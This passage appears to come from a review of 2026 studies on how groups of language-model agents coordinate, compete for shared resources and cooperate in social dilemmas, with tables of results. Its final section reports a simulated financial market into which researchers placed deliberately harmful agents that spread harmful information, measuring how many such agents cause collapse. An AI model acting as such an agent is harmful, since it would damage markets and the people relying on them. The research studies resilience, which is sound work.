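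A follow-up paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), found that the effect of sophistication depends on the resource's capacity. Seven agents, each a very small model such as GPT-2, repeatedly competed for a resource. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, mixing different models and letting agents adapt to past results increased overload. When it could serve more than half, the same changes reduced overload almost to zero. The boundary stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. However, the simple population that did best under scarcity had an advantage, because Johnson set its agents' rate of requests to match the capacity.

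### Coordinating when everyone wants the same result

Larger groups can also do worse when no agent gains at another's expense. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number every round, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

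The table shows the share of games solved when players learned the size of the error. The models reasoned step by step, and the human results come from an experiment published in 2011.

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 48% |
| 4–7 | 64% | 80% | 72% | 12% | 4% |
| 10–17 | 50% | 30% | 45% | 0% | 5% |

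People and models both did much worse in larger groups. The two DeepSeek models matched or beat people in groups of up to seven but did worse than people in the largest groups. Each figure for those largest groups comes from only 20 games. When players learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 solved more games than people did at every group size.

The game gets harder with more players because their corrections add up, so a habit that works in a small group can fail in a large one. If the total is 20 too low and each of three players adds 20, the total rises by 60 and ends up 40 too high. In general, if each of n players corrects a fraction f of the error, the next error is (1 − nf) times the last one. When f is 1/4, four players hit the target in one round. Seven players get closer each round, with the total alternating between too high and too low, but with ten players the error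 grows by half each round.

On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error each time, while model groups corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. Some people also kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In groups of two or three, 4% of players did this, compared with 19% in the largest groups. No model agent ever did. Maini and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to repeat its guesses, and groups often solved the most games when agents repeated guesses some of the time instead of always or never.

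### Strategies written as code

In other situations, agents have a reason to take more than their share. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share a service with a usage limit. Each assistant serves its own user best by making many requests, but if they all do so, the service slows down for everyone.

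To study large groups cheaply, the researchers had models write strategies instead of choosing every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one. The programs could react to how many other players had cooperated in earlier rounds, and they played three games of 20 rounds each:

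- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double and all players share them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute. Players who don't contribute also keep one unit.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests heavily in the first round, nothing is left.

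Willis and colleagues first ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents with different mixtures of selfish and collective strategies from the same model. They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Each user plays in groups of 4 or 64 and compares results with a randomly chosen user. The better the other user did, the more likely the first is to copy that user's model and attitude.

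The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

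In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare was low. Collective strategies survived better in groups of four because chance sometimes put several collective users together. Such a group earns a lot, and other users copy its members. Random mixing makes groups of 64 similar to one another, so collective users in them rarely get this advantage. The result held when users played more games between comparisons and when they copied success more or less strongly. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, so it doesn't predict how quickly real users would change.

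### Separating size from incentives

The larger groups also had different incentives, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. In the public goods game, players in a group of n get back 2/n of each unit they contribute. The return falls from 0.50 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.50 to 0.97. Classical game theory predicts that purely selfish players contribute nothing at either size. But the larger loss gives users who copy success more reason to stop contributing, whether the players are language models, people or simple programs.

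In the other two games, too, one player's choice matters less in a larger group. In the collective-risk game, a contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. If the others each contribute half the time, this happens with probability 0.375 in a group of four and 0.10 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, one player's restraint saves 1/8 of the stock in a group of four but only 1/128 in a group of 64.

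It is hard to change the group's size without changing the incentives. With 64 players, contributions would have to be multiplied by 32 for each contributor to get back half of each unit they put in, but full cooperation would then be worth 16 times as much to each player as in a group of four. As with computing budgets, an experimenter has to decide what to hold constant.

Groups of only collective strategies give better evidence about the effect of size, because no member has instructions to be selfish or copies another. In the common-pool game, these groups achieved high welfare at every size when the strategies came from Claude or GPT. Gemini's collective strategies did well in groups of four but reached only about 50% welfare in groups of 64. Larger groups can therefore do worse even when every agent has instructions to help the group, but this depends on the model.

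### Agents that pay their share whatever the risk

Some models cooperate by habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a different collective-risk game, in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only when p is above 1/2.

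Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level from 10% to 100%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, so strong caution could explain only the contributions at nonzero risk. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still contributed their full share at a risk of 10%.

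Always paying exactly the fair share works only if every agent does it. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. Qwen3-235B agents usually paid for nine rounds and then stopped, and when one of them replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that paid more than necessary could still reach the target despite the missing payment. Without that surplus, larger groups are more likely to fall short. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of missing one payment, the chance of falling short is 11% for a group of six and 87% for a group of 100.

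Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that copy successful models. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favored Qwen, which contributed least, because within any one group the player who contributes less always keeps more, even if the group fails as a result. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, copying favored Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents could compare themselves with members of more successful groups. Adding agents therefore increased cooperation when they formed additional groups, whereas in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, cooperation fell when each group grew.

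### How many harmful agents a population can withstand

None of the agents discussed so far set out to cause harm. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) added deliberately harmful agents to a simulated financial market, where agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days. The market counts as collapsed if harmful information spreads widely and prices or trading conditions are also severely disrupted. The researchers varied the number of harmful agents to find the point at which half the runs collapsed.

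| Agents in the market | Harmful share at which half the runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

The larger market withstood a larger number of harmful agents, but a smaller percentage. Whether growth makes a market safer therefore depends on whether the number of harmful agents grows with it. If 3% of agents are harmful, a market of 100 has three and will probably survive, while a market of 2,000 has 60 and will probably collapse. If each market has ten harmful agents, the small one will probably collapse and the large one will probably survive.

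Simple rules controlled most of these agents, and language models controlled only a few. The pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, so the pattern seems to come mainly from the structure of the simulated market. How widely messages traveled mattered more than how readily agents believed them. Doubling each agent's average number of connections lowered the harmful share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents follow social information more closely had no clear effect.
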